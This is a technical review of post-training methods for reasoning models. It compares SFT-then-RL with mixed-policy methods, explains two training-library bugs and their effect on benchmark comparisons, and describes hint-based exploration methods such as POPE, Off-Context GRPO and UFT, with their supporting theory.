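The initial SFT raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, the kind of head start the two-stage argument relies on. Yet after the first round of reinforcement learning, R1 was still behind R1-Zero in mathematics, and it never matched R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese high-school olympiad. In coding, R1 at that point beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces but was behind on SWE-bench Verified and Aider-Polyglot. The two models also differed in their training data and rewards, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the initial SFT, but they show that a base model this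 strong could learn from reinforcement learning without it.

Smaller models had more trouble learning from reinforcement learning alone. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one made no meaningful gain on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, did learn this way and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024.

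### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also compared imitation with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy of the model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It trained another only by distillation, having it imitate about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
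|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

*DAPO* (2025) improves on this reinforcement learning run, reporting 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model in half as many steps, after several changes to GRPO. Dynamic sampling gave the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%. The distilled model still scores more than 22 points higher.

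This is good evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model can learn more from a much stronger teacher than from its own attempts. It is only indirect evidence for the two-stage recipe, because DeepSeek did not follow distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected this second stage to raise the scores substantially but left the experiment to others.

### How recent models use the two stages

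Developers now often repeat the stages. *What Broke & Why* describes R1's training as a loop in which each stage supplies material for the next, and finds a similar sequence in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT as teaching the basic reasoning skills that reinforcement learning later combines. Solar Open's developers also ran some reinforcement learning early and added the successful solutions to the SFT data.

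Training can also branch after SFT. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Instruct and Thinking versions of Mellum 2, each trained with its own SFT stage and then a final RLVR run. The Thinking version's run includes harder mathematics.

*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers went back to SFT when reinforcement learning stalled. Their second reinforcement learning run brought little improvement and eventually became unstable. They judged that more SFT would use computation more efficiently than continuing the run, and they used the new SFT stage to double the length of text the model could handle, from about 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. They then began a third reinforcement learning run.

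These choices show that the recipe is practical, but none of the developers report comparing it with mixed-policy training. Limozin and colleagues made the best direct comparison, after checking the software used in the earlier ones.

### A bug that discarded most of each batch

A batch of long solutions rarely fits in a GPU's memory, so training software splits it into micro-batches, processes them one at a time, and sums their gradients before updating the model. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save more memory by moving the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, to the CPU. With this option on, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the CPU.

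Suppose a batch has four micro-batches, and their gradients for one parameter are −0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Each counts for a quarter, so the correct gradient is

$$\frac{-0.2+0.8+1.0+0.8}{4}=0.6$$

With the bug, the optimizer receives only $-0.2/4=-0.05$. The gradient is much too small and, in this case, points the wrong way.

The small size of the gradients probably did less harm than the missing data. The SFT runs used Adam, which scales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so it largely compensates for gradients that are always too small. But Adam can't recover the information in the other three micro-batches, so in this example the model would process every demonstration in the batch and learn from only a quarter of them.

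DeepSpeed introduced the bug in September 2024 with a change titled *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*. A comment on the change pointed out the problem, but the faulty code stayed in place. Limozin eventually wrote the correction, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which adds up the gradients from every micro-batch.

### A bug that gave tokens unequal weight

The other bug was in OpenRLHF, the software that the LUFFY team used for its SFT models. The SFT loss should be an average over all the demonstration tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged within each mini-batch and then took the average of those averages. If mini-batch $b$ has $n_b$ tokens with a total loss of $S_b$, and there are $B$ mini-batches, the two results are

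$$L_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b n_b},\qquad L_{\text{buggy}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_b\frac{S_b}{n_b}$$

If one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.4, the correct loss is $(900+1{,}600)/5{,}000=0.5$, but OpenRLHF would compute $(0.9+0.4)/2=0.65$. This gives each token in the shorter mini-batch four times the weight of a token in the longer one.

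The same error occurred when several GPUs each averaged their own share of a batch. It does no harm in pretraining, where developers usually pack text into blocks of equal length, but it affects SFT because demonstrations vary in length. Some versions of SFT deliberately give each solution equal weight, whatever its length. This error instead made a token's weight depend on which other solutions shared its mini-batch, which made the training loss more erratic.

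### Why the bugs favoured mixed-policy methods

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT in OpenRLHF, with the bugs fixed separately and together. They also trained it in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, from three runs each.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
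| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug accounts for most of the 5.7-point loss. In the published comparisons, it affected only the SFT models, which were trained with software that relied on DeepSpeed, while the mixed-policy methods ran in verl. The averaging bug was less clearly limited to the SFT models, because early versions of verl also contained it. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in their own runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT.

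Some weak baselines came from training settings rather than bugs. SRFT trained its SFT model with a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch size twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues copied SRFT's settings, the SFT model averaged 48.3, compared with 53.8 under LUFFY's settings. SRFT's lead over SFT on these benchmarks therefore shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1. Prefix-RFT took its baselines from the LUFFY paper. The evidence is less certain for ReLIFT and HPT, which did not publish their full SFT settings.

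### The corrected scores

For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues used the 46,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solutions from the LUFFY paper. They trained the model on these solutions for three epochs, then ran 500 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. They repeated the whole process three times with different random seeds. The scores marked "reported" come from the papers that introduced each method.

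| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT-then-RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, reported | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, reported | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, reported | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, reported | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, reproduced | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, reproduced | 48.8 | 56.2 |

In mathematics, SFT alone beat LUFFY, ReLIFT and Prefix-RFT and came within a point of the other two mixed-policy methods. Adding reinforcement learning put the two-stage model 3.8 points ahead of SRFT, the best of those methods. The two-stage average varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so lucky seeds for the two-stage model are unlikely to explain the lead.

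The bugs may not explain the whole reversal. In the HPT paper, SFT followed by GRPO scored 46.5 on the same six benchmarks, 10.5 points below the corrected result. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT score by only 5.7 points, on a slightly different set of benchmarks. Better settings in one of the two stages may account for the rest of the gap.

Reinforcement learning was especially useful outside mathematics. After SFT, the model scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, no better than guessing among the four options. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, it scored 40.6%. Its mathematics answers also shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700, as the model lost some of the expert's wordiness but kept the gains from imitation.

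The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen far less mathematics in pretraining. On five mathematics benchmarks, SFT alone averaged 33.9 and SFT-then-RL averaged 43.7. HPT, the best mixed-policy method, averaged 21.5, and LUFFY averaged 14.4. The published HPT score used a simpler prompt because earlier teams had found that Llama couldn't follow the full one. The model that Limozin and colleagues trained with SFT followed the full prompt without difficulty, which suggests that the earlier SFT models had learned too little.

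### Fifty steps of reinforcement learning

The two-stage model had more training than its competitors, so Limozin and colleagues also tested a version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning. This version averaged 55.6 on the mathematics benchmarks and 59.2 on the others.

They estimated compute by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters, training on one token takes about $6N$ operations, and generating one takes about $2N$. With 7 billion parameters and solutions of 4,200 tokens, SFT on one demonstration takes about $1.8\times10^{14}$ operations. Generating and training on eight rollouts of the same length takes $1.9\times10^{15}$, more than ten times as many. Three passes through all the demonstrations therefore take little compute compared with a long reinforcement learning run.

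| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Operations ($\times10^{19}$) | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 55.6 |
| LUFFY, reproduced | 6.7 | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT, reproduced | 8.8 | 48.8 |

By the same arithmetic, the full 500-step version would take about $14.5\times10^{19}$ operations, more than twice as many as LUFFY, so the shorter run is the stronger evidence that the two-stage recipe is more efficient.

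It did have one advantage, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ in the reinforcement learning stage, five times that of the full run, while LUFFY and ReLIFT kept their original settings. Yan, Schwing and Wang had found that plain reinforcement learning improved at this higher rate, and they suspect that a low learning rate also limited the performance of SRFT's published model. Mixed-policy methods might close some of the gap with better tuning.

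The comparison varies the amount of imitation as well as the order of training. In 500 steps of 128 problems, LUFFY went through the demonstrations about 1.4 times and gave most of their tokens much less weight than SFT does. The two-stage model went through them three times at full weight, with a learning rate 50 times that of its later reinforcement learning. Some of the two-stage model's lead may come from learning more from the same demonstrations, and a mixed-policy method with a much stronger imitation term might benefit in the same way.

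### Where the two-stage recipe remains unproven

SRFT's reported score on the three benchmarks outside mathematics is 62.5, still higher than the two-stage model's 59.9. That lead is hard to assess because SRFT has proved difficult to reproduce. When Yan, Schwing and Wang tried the HPT team's version, training kept collapsing.

Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each and relied on published scores for the other three methods. The gaps on Llama are too wide for this to matter much, but SRFT's 3.8-point deficit on Qwen is less certain. Limozin and colleagues also trained only on mathematics, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. None of the teams they criticised seems to have published a reply.

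They also did not try mixed-policy training after a sound SFT stage, which might improve on both approaches. An earlier experiment addresses this possibility. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training*, first trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of 889,000 demonstrations until SFT brought little further gain. From that same checkpoint, they continued with either reinforcement learning alone or a mixed-policy method. To estimate where each run would level off, they fitted its scores to the curve

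$$P(x)=P_0+\frac{A-P_0}{1+(x/C)^{-B}}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting score, $x$ the computation spent, and $A$ the ceiling that the score approaches. $C$ is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises.

The estimated ceiling was 74.3 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and 72.7 for LUFFY, the best of the mixed-policy methods. So continued imitation after SFT did not help. The difference is small, though, and the ceilings are extrapolated. Grade-school problems also made up 61% of the test set, so differences on hard problems would have less effect on the score. When Ding and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B without SFT, LUFFY and HPT improved notably faster than the alternatives, so mixed-policy training may still suit a model that already has a lot of mathematical knowledge.

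### When to stop imitating

Ding and colleagues recommend deciding when to end the SFT stage by watching the loss on demonstrations held out from training. They got the highest final performance ceilings by switching to reinforcement learning once that loss had stopped falling or had just begun to rise. The model's score after SFT is a less reliable guide. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* shows that a model that scores higher than another after SFT can end up worse after reinforcement learning.

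Ding and colleagues also found that the number of demonstrations had the largest effect on the final ceiling, and that harder demonstrations raised it further. This contradicts the view that about a thousand well-chosen solutions are enough, at least when reinforcement learning follows.

A few examples can help a lot on easy problems. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. SFT on a few examples meant to teach only the form of a solution led to a pass@1 score 39 points higher than GRPO alone, even when the examples contained errors. With 32 attempts per problem, GRPO alone already reached 80.1% and the gain was less than 10 points, so most of the benefit was sharpening.

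## The case for using expert solutions as hints and not as targets

Mixed-policy training and the two-stage recipe both train a model to reproduce expert solutions. But a model may be able to follow a solution it could not have written. POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), which Yuxiao Qu, Amrith Setlur and colleagues introduced in January 2026, relies on this. It puts the opening of a human solution in the prompt as a hint, lets the model write the rest, and trains only on what the model wrote.

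The approach suits the solutions that people have written. Most competition problems come with a short human solution, but few come with the long working, including false starts, that reasoning models produce. Qu, Setlur and colleagues argue that imitating the short solutions distorts the model's own way of reasoning, and in their experiments SFT on them did far worse than plain reinforcement learning. Many problems also need such help. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, reports that Qwen3-4B correctly answered fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a common training set, when given 32 attempts at each.

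### From a human solution to a hint

The main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that already reasons at length. The method has four steps:

1. Sample 128 solutions to each candidate problem, with up to 32,000 tokens per solution, and keep only the problems with no correct answer. The main training set has 256 of them.
2. Cut the human solution at several evenly spaced points and find the shortest opening with which the base model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, take a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
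3. Put the problem and the opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
4. Run GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the problems.

Because the hint is part of the prompt, the model is not trained to reproduce it. Every token in the update comes from the model itself, so there is also no need to set the expert's token probabilities to 1, as LUFFY did.

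One of the paper's examples asks for the smallest $\lambda$, given whole numbers $n \ge 4k$, such that

$$\frac{a_1}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_{1+k}^2}}+\frac{a_2}{\sqrt{a_2^2+\dots+a_{2+k}^2}}+\dots+\frac{a_n}{\sqrt{a_n^2+\dots+a_{n+k}^2}}\le\lambda$$

for all positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, where the sequence starts again from $a_1$ after $a_n$. The hint gives names to the parts of the sum and suggests looking for a lower bound on $\lambda$ with the sequence $a_i = x^{i-1}$ for a small $x$. It stops there. The model still has to notice that each number is now tiny compared with the one before, so that $n-k$ of the fractions approach 1 and the other $k$, whose denominators include $a_1$, approach 0. The sum therefore approaches $n-k$, and the model has to decide whether any other sequence does better.

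In an ablation in the earlier version, hints worked best when they gave only the shortest effective opening of the solution. Random openings did about as well on the training problems and AIME 2025 but worse on HMMT 2025 and on held-out hard problems. Always giving the first quarter of the solution reduced the share of unsolved problems no faster than plain reinforcement learning did. The paper's suggested explanation is that a long opening makes some problems so easy that they dominate training.

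### Why more exploration was not enough

Qu, Setlur and colleagues tested three standard ways to make a model try more varied solutions, and none helped it solve more hard problems. If a model could find correct solutions on its own this way, it wouldn't need hints.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Looser clipping lets one update raise the probability of an unlikely token further. Both changes tended to make training unstable. According to the paper, looser clipping does this because a rare success contains many low-probability tokens, and a single update cannot make the whole solution likely. The update raises the probability of some tokens much more than others, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe", which could be followed by many different continuations. Repeated updates then make the model's output more random without making the successful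 solution easier to find.

The third change was to optimise pass@k directly instead of the average reward. For a group of $n$ rollouts with $c$ successes, the version they tested gives each success a weight of $k/n$ and each failure a weight of

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that $k-1$ other rollouts from the group include a success. A failure earns this credit because a set of $k$ attempts counts as solved if at least one succeeds. This is meant to stop the model from settling on one solution too early.

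On hard problems this weakens a signal that is already scarce. Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds. With $k=1$, the failures have zero weight. With $k=4$, each failure has 43% of the weight of the success, and with $k=8$ it has the same weight, so the update no longer favours the correct solution. If all eight rollouts fail, every weight is zero, as in GRPO. In the experiments, raising $k$ lowered both the average success rate and the number of problems the model could solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a weakness in these objectives, although not specifically on problems with almost no successes. Even with pass@16 as its target, a method that optimises pass@k directly scored lower on pass@16 than one that combines the signal from many values of $k$.

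### How easy problems get in the way

Another approach is to add easier problems so that the model can apply the skills it learns from them to the hard ones. This worked in the experiments with synthetic arithmetic, where practice on problems of 11–14 operations helped with longer ones, but it hurt performance in the POPE experiments. Plain reinforcement learning on the 256 hard problems alone brought pass@1 on them to 13.6%. With 256 easy problems added, pass@1 on the hard problems reached only 8.2%, and with 1,000 added, only 2.2%.

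Less practice may explain part of the decline, because when 1,000 easy problems are added to a run of the same length, the model sees each hard problem only about a fifth as often. But pass@32 on the hard problems levelled off with the mixture, while it kept rising when the model trained on hard problems alone.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues attribute the plateau to ray interference, which Schaul and colleagues described in 2019 in other kinds of reinforcement learning. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, and reinforcement learning gets most of its signal from problems the model already solves sometimes. Updates on those problems make the model more likely to repeat its current approaches, which can lower its chance of finding a different approach to a problem it has not solved. The model then gets even less signal from that problem.

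To isolate the effect, one experiment trained the model on a hard problem paired with an unrelated easy problem, a related easy problem, or the same hard problem with a hint. The base model had a similar success rate on the three companion problems.

- With the unrelated problem, the model soon earned rewards on the easy problem but almost stopped improving on the hard one. It learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone.
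- With the related problem, it learned slightly faster than on the hard problem alone, but progress was still slow.
- With the hinted version, it improved most smoothly on the hard problem.

The companion problems were equally difficult, so the differences must come from how each one relates to the hard problem. This also explains the apparent conflict with the arithmetic experiments, where the easier problems used exactly the same operations as the harder ones. However, a test with a single hard problem cannot show how strong the interference is in a typical training set.

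Larger runs are consistent with this. In a typical run in the earlier version of the paper, the share of problems the model could not solve in 16 attempts fell for about 100 steps and then rose. After 150 steps, the model failed some problems that the base model could solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) updated Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems with a given number of successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. These problems could still change the model because failures earned a reward of −1. Training on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. This supports the claim that practice on solved problems can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but a general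 loss of variety would produce the same result without any conflict between particular problems.

### How a hint can help once it is gone

The model has to solve test problems without hints, and POPE never trains it to write them. Its explanation for why hinted practice still helps starts from two requirements for success:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{reaching a promising position}) \times P(\text{finishing from there})$$

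Suppose that, without a hint, the model reaches a promising position in 2% of its attempts and can finish from there 2% of the time. Its success rate is 0.04%, and about one in 300 groups of eight rollouts contains a success. A hint puts the model in the promising position every time, so it can practise finishing. If practice raises its chance of finishing to 50%, its success rate without the hint rises to 1%, and about one in 13 groups contains a success. Reinforcement learning on the unhinted version can then teach the model to reach the promising position more often.

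Training with hints only works if the model sometimes reaches a position similar to the hinted one by itself. Qu, Setlur and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes this more likely. Reasoning models restate the problem, check earlier steps and backtrack, so a hinted rollout often goes back over the steps in the hint and explores positions closer to the start of the problem, some of which the model may be able to reach without help.

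The earlier version of the paper gives a more concrete account. In a hinted rollout, the model often restates the hint in its own words before continuing. If the rollout succeeds, the update reinforces this paraphrase along with the rest of the model's output. When the model later sees the problem without a hint, it begins by restating the problem in the same way and may then supply the missing steps. With POPE, the model therefore learns some of the hint's content, but from its own paraphrase instead of the expert's text.

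To test the explanation, Qu, Setlur and colleagues instructed the model to continue from the hint without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model solved more of the hinted problems than with the normal instruction, but its pass@32 on the unhinted versions was lower. This is good evidence that restating the hint helps the gain from easier practice carry over to the unhinted problems. It does not show whether the benefit comes from backtracking to earlier positions or from learning to write the hint's content, because the new instruction discouraged both.

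What a model learns from hints may be quite general. On the inequality above, the model trained with the normal instruction considered making later numbers much smaller than earlier ones and identified the conflict this causes when the sequence starts again, but it did not use the sequence $x^{i-1}$ from the hint. The model trained with the modified instruction tried making all the numbers equal and did not explore extreme cases.

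Restatement may also help explain why Prefix-RFT gained nothing from expert openings that it left out of the update. In Prefix-RFT, the opening was the start of the answer itself, so the model had less reason to repeat it. The two experiments also differed in their problems, base models and opening lengths.

### Results with and without hints

The table compares POPE with plain reinforcement learning on the same problems. All scores are for problems without hints.

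| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

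When the model trained only on hard problems, hints added about 2 points to pass@1 and almost 10 points to pass@16, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve occasionally. Hints improved pass@1 much more when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, which is closer to how developers train models in practice. With the easy problems included, POPE kept nearly all of its progress on the hard problems, while plain reinforcement learning lost most of its progress on them.

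The hard problems in the table are also the training problems, so the model could have memorised some answers, and AIME and HMMT are a better test of general skill. With easy problems in the mixture, hints made no difference to pass@1 on AIME 2025, but on the harder HMMT 2025 they raised pass@1 by 3.4 points and pass@16 by about 10. In the earlier version of the paper, the method also did better than plain reinforcement learning on held-out problems of similar difficulty to the training set. It worked whether the openings came from human solutions or from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model.

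The base model could score 7.4% at pass@16 on problems chosen because it had failed each one 128 times, since those failures don't show that its success rate is zero. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of producing 128 failures in a row, and about a 7.7% chance of at least one success in 16 new attempts. If every success rate were equally plausible beforehand, the average rate after 128 failures would be 1 in 130, or 0.8%, slightly above the 0.6% the base model scored. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Off-Context GRPO* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 4.7% at pass@16 on problems it had failed 64 times.

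The hard set was therefore difficult for plain reinforcement learning but still provided some signal. At a success rate of 0.6%, about 5% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success, which explains how training without hints could reach 13.6%.

### Tests by other teams

Agrawal and colleagues built their own version of POPE and trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on problems from MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 595 problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. The table shows pass@1 on the hard training problems and averages over three other problem sets: past AIME contests, Chinese university entrance exams and OmniMath. Results for the largest model are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each.

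| Model | Training | Hard training problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 1.0 | 27.8 | 49.6 |
| 7B | POPE | 6.8 | 30.3 | 51.4 |
| 7B | Off-Context GRPO | 6.2 | 31.7 | 51.4 |
| 3B | GRPO | 1.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3B | POPE | 6.1 | 24.0 | 44.6 |
| 3B | Off-Context GRPO | 1.3 | 25.2 | 45.8 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 1.8 | 17.6 | 39.0 |
| 1.5B | POPE | 2.9 | 17.9 | 39.6 |
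| 1.5B | Off-Context GRPO | 2.5 | 19.4 | 38.5 |

POPE helped all three models on the hard training problems, but its advantage on other problems was 2.5 points for the largest model and only 0.5 and 0.3 for the smaller ones. A 3-billion-parameter model apparently learned to solve its training problems without getting much better at mathematics in general. These models write much shorter solutions than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so they may also have fewer chances to restate a hint and return to earlier steps.

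Agrawal and colleagues object that POPE rewards the model for doing well with a hint, though it will later have to solve problems without one. Off-Context GRPO keeps the hinted rollouts but multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability without the hint to its probability with the hint. A step that the model would take only after reading the hint therefore gets less credit.

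This correction aligns training with the final task, but it can remove much of the hint's intended benefit. Let $p$ be the success rate without the hint and $q$ the rate with it. If the correction applied to whole solutions, it would multiply the credit for successes by $p/q$ on average and the penalty for failures by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $q = 20\%$, successes would keep 0.5% of their credit, while the penalty for failures would grow by a quarter. The token-by-token version is milder, but the same effect may explain why the 3-billion-parameter model hardly improved on its hard training problems with the correction. It still did better than POPE on the other problems.

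Adjusting the hints during training may also help small models. *Max Out GRPO Signal* changes the length of the opening as the model improves. With the same computation, its method had a higher pass@1 on hard mathematics than both plain GRPO and a method with fixed openings, and the gain was larger for smaller models.

The clearest evidence against using hints alone comes from a logic puzzle. In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on hard examples of Survo, in which the player fills a grid with numbers to match given row and column totals. POPE-style openings written by a stronger model helped little. Openings taken from correct solutions did not help much either, so errors in the hints were not the main problem. When the small model was also trained to match the stronger model's token probabilities on the opening, it solved 45.9% of test puzzles on average. Letting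 the small model write the first 512 tokens before the stronger model took over raised this to 50.7%.

Of the two requirements for success, the small model could practise finishing the puzzle but seems not to have learned to reach the right position by itself. Qu, Setlur and colleagues expect such a limit. They write that when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, following a human solution may not be enough, and the solution may have to supply training targets after all.

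### Hints that are not openings

A hint can also state a useful idea without giving the first steps of a solution. *RLAD* (2025) trains models to propose "reasoning abstractions", short statements of a technique or fact that may help with a problem. For the inequality above, an abstraction might be to test sequences whose terms shrink very quickly. The first examples came from a stronger model, o4-mini, which summarised the useful ideas in solution attempts by Qwen3 models. The model being trained still has to work out how to apply the idea, so it does more of the reasoning itself than when it continues an expert's partial solution.

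Choosing how much a hint should reveal is difficult. *KnowRL* (2026) warns that a very vague abstraction may give the model nothing it can use on a hard problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to make this choice by writing a hint from the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. The second model gets more reward when the hint leads to a mixture of successes and failures, and when the successful solutions are ones the first model could plausibly have written without the hint.

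## Why starting from partial solutions makes exploration cheaper

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each a choice between two options, and the only reward comes at the end, if all 20 choices are right. A learner that guesses succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, so it needs about a million attempts on average to earn its first reward. It learns almost nothing from each failure, which rules out only one sequence and doesn't show which step was wrong.

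Suppose the learner starts with the first 19 steps of a correct solution. It only has to guess the last one, which takes two attempts on average. Next, it starts with the first 18. It has already learned the last step, so it again has only one to guess. Working backwards like this, it learns all 20 steps in about 40 attempts. Starting halfway with no practice on the later steps helps much less, because the learner still needs about 1,024 attempts to find the remaining ten.

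The arithmetic shows why partial solutions beat unaided reinforcement learning, but it gives no reason to prefer them to SFT, because a learner with a complete solution could copy it without making any attempts. The choice between partial solutions and SFT depends on whether the model can copy the solution and how copying affects the rest of its reasoning.

### From exponential to polynomial

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, turn the example into a theorem. They model problem solving as a tree in which every point offers $B$ possible next steps and every complete solution has $H$ steps. For any reinforcement learning algorithm without hints, there is a problem of this size on which it must try at least

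$$\frac{B^H}{4}$$

complete solutions before it can succeed in half of its attempts. If $K$ different solutions are correct, the bound falls to $B^H/4K$. With hints from a correct solution, their algorithm needs a number of attempts on the order of

$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between a correct answer and the next best outcome. It was 0.9 in their experiments, which gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format.

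The first expression grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and the second grows only as its fifth power. For 40 two-way choices, the lower bound without hints is about 275 billion attempts, while the second expression is about 120 million, ignoring an unknown constant. But for 20 choices the numbers are about 260,000 and 3.8 million, so the theorem does not guarantee a saving in the example where working backwards took 40 attempts. The bound is loose partly because it covers an algorithm that shifts its probabilities gradually, whereas the learner in the example settles each step after one success.

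The lower bound also describes the worst case, in which the learner has no information about which step is right. A pretrained model starts with more information, but it still rarely completes long solutions. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 20 steps in 12% of attempts and 200 steps in about one attempt in 1.4 billion. The coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues would grow at the same exponential rate.

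### Hints that shrink during training

UFT (Unified Fine-Tuning) puts the first few sentences of a human solution in the prompt, five at most, and reveals fewer of them as training goes on. At step $t$ it reveals each of the five with probability

$$p_t = 0.05 + 0.45\left(1+\cos\frac{(t+1)\pi}{300}\right)$$

and shows the model an opening of that many sentences. At the start, $p_t$ is 0.95 and the model sees all five sentences 77% of the time. By step 300 it is 0.05 and the model sees none of them 77% of the time. The last 200 steps use no hints. Liu and colleagues chose random lengths because these solutions have few sentences, so removing one from every hint at the same moment would change the task abruptly and make training unstable.

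Unlike POPE, which only shows the model its hints, UFT also trains on them. For a hint of $l$ steps, it adds this term to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\beta\sum_{h=0}^{l-1}\log\pi_\theta(a_h^\star\mid s_h^\star),\qquad \beta=0.001$$

Here $a_h^\star$ is the step that the human solution takes from position $s_h^\star$. UFT becomes SFT when the hint is a complete solution, and ordinary reinforcement learning when there is no hint. UFT adds the extra term because a rollout yields only a right-or-wrong signal, while a demonstration provides a target for every token.

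The table gives average accuracy for models trained on a number puzzle, on MATH problems and on logic puzzles.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 17.3 |
| UFT | 9.5 | 30.9 |

The small model gained most, as the theory suggests. On the logic puzzles, it rarely found a correct answer by itself, but with UFT it found some at every training step. The larger model could already earn rewards, and it did slightly worse with UFT than with plain reinforcement learning.

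Easier exploration alone did not bring small models up to the level of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With the same shrinking hints but no training on them, the models did better than with R³, an earlier method that draws hint lengths uniformly throughout training. But Llama-3.2-1B did worse this way than with SFT alone. Adding the likelihood term closed the gap with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, so these models apparently needed to learn something from the human text that they did not learn from rewards.

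### When the expert's steps are too large

A strong model may do in one step what a small model needs several steps to do. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) models this mismatch as a walk along a line from position 0 to position $K$. The expert reaches $K$ in $T$ jumps of two or more positions. The student can only move to a neighbouring position, so SFT on the expert's jumps teaches it nothing.

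Reinforcement learning then has to start from an untrained student, which moves left or right at random and earns a reward only if it reaches $K$ within $L$ moves. A random walk typically needs about $K^2$ moves to get that far. With a much tighter limit, its chance of success is at most $2e^{-K^2/2L}$ per attempt. Even after $e^{K^2/4L}$ attempts, the chance that it has earned any reward is at most $2e^{-K^2/4L}$. (The lemma as printed gives this as the probability of failure, but the paper's later discussion has it the right way round.)

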